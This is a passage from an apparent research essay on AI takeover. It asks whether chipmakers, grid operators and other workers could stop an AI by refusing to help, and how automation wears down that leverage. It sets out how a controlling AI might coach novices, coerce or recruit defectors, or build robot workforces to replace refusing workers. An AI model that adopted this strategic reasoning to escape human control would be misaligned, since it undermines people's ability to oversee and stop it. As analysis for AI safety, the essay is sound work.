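| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

If data centres had been growing quickly before the refusal, most of the chips would be nearly new and the AI could wait longer. After five years it would still have about half of them. Real chips would not all fail at exactly six years, and an AI might make some last longer by using them less.

Five years may be long enough to train replacements. According to *The Silicon Leash*, American engineers for TSMC's factory in Arizona needed 12 to 18 months of training in Taiwan from experienced colleagues who wanted to teach them. Training would take longer without such colleagues. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each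 know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AIs on much of this knowledge by then, because replacing scarce chip engineers would be profitable. She adds that AIs may also become much better at learning an unfamiliar task from textbooks and by trial and error. Lee's case is also more extreme than a refusal, because after a refusal most of the engineers would still be alive and some would probably help.

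An AI could also use unskilled people in place of the experts. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects AI to direct human workers before autonomous robot factories replace them, and estimates that this first stage alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects faster change. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he suggests that superintelligent AI could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks and convert car factories to make robots, creating a robot economy within months.

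Coaching could replace some kinds of knowledge more easily than others. An AI can tell a novice which valve to open, but it cannot give him a welder's manual skill by talking to him, just as Polanyi's cyclist could not have learned to balance from a lecture. The AI would also have to replace more than the people in the chip factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists other things automated industry would need, including refined silicon, machine tools, robot parts, energy, roads and bridges. People could refuse to help with any of these, but the AI would have years to find substitutes for most of them.

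Grid operators could therefore do more to stop an AI than chipmakers could, even though chipmakers are probably harder to replace. But grid operators would also do far more immediate harm to everyone else, and they would have to agree to act before the AI had secured its own electricity.

### Losing leverage before any conflict

People may lose most of this leverage before they have any reason to use it, because employers find that machines can do the work more cheaply. The MIRI essay gives the example of two investment firms that use equally good AIs. One employs a team to check every trade its AI recommends, while the other follows the recommendations blindly. Once AIs reliably outperform human traders, the second firm will make far more money, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Firms that insist on human checks will lose business to those that don't.

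Cotra describes three milestones in this process. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could produce at least a little without any people. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing all the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human who teams up with a strong program can at best defer to its moves.

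If workers in a sector that had reached adequacy refused to cooperate, output might still fall by 95 percent, and the AI might need years to recover. But the workers could no longer be sure of stopping it completely. After supremacy, their refusal would make things easier for the AI. In 2026 Cotra thought AI research was very close to adequacy and might reach supremacy a few years later. She expected the production of chips, power and everything else AI systems run on to follow once companies had built enough robots.

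For a while, automation might make the remaining workers more powerful. If each of the twenty stages in the staffing example went from 100 experts to 10, the AI's chance of staffing them all would fall from 0.9995 to 0.0002. But if the AI also automated fifteen of the stages, its chance of staffing the other five would be 0.12, and it would have only 50 experts to persuade or coerce. Cotra similarly thinks that once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could matter a great deal.

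*The Silicon Leash* argues that automation would also threaten an AI. The paper predicts that AI will put so many office workers out of a job that demand for goods collapses, and chip factories close because they cannot cover their costs. An AI would then have reason to cooperate with people before this happened. The argument is weaker for an AI that has already taken control, because it could order the factories and their suppliers to keep running whether or not they made a profit.

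People in one country could lose their leverage over an AI because of what happens in another. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that takes power in one country with human help, builds a large robot workforce there, and then attacks the others. Workers elsewhere could refuse to sell it parts or machines while it was building the robots, if they knew what it was doing, but afterwards it might not need anything from them.

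Automation would also remove people whose refusal matters even if they have no special skill. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, points out that employees may refuse to do something illegal or may report it to the public, and that most soldiers would not obey an order to fire on civilians. An army of robots would not restrain its commander this way, whether the commander was a person or an AI.

It may be hard to tell when people have lost the power to stop an AI by refusing to help. Cotra expects a period in which AIs and robots do most of the work of producing AI, people still do odd tasks, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are. A company could find out by sending them all home, but it would have little reason to try while they were still useful.
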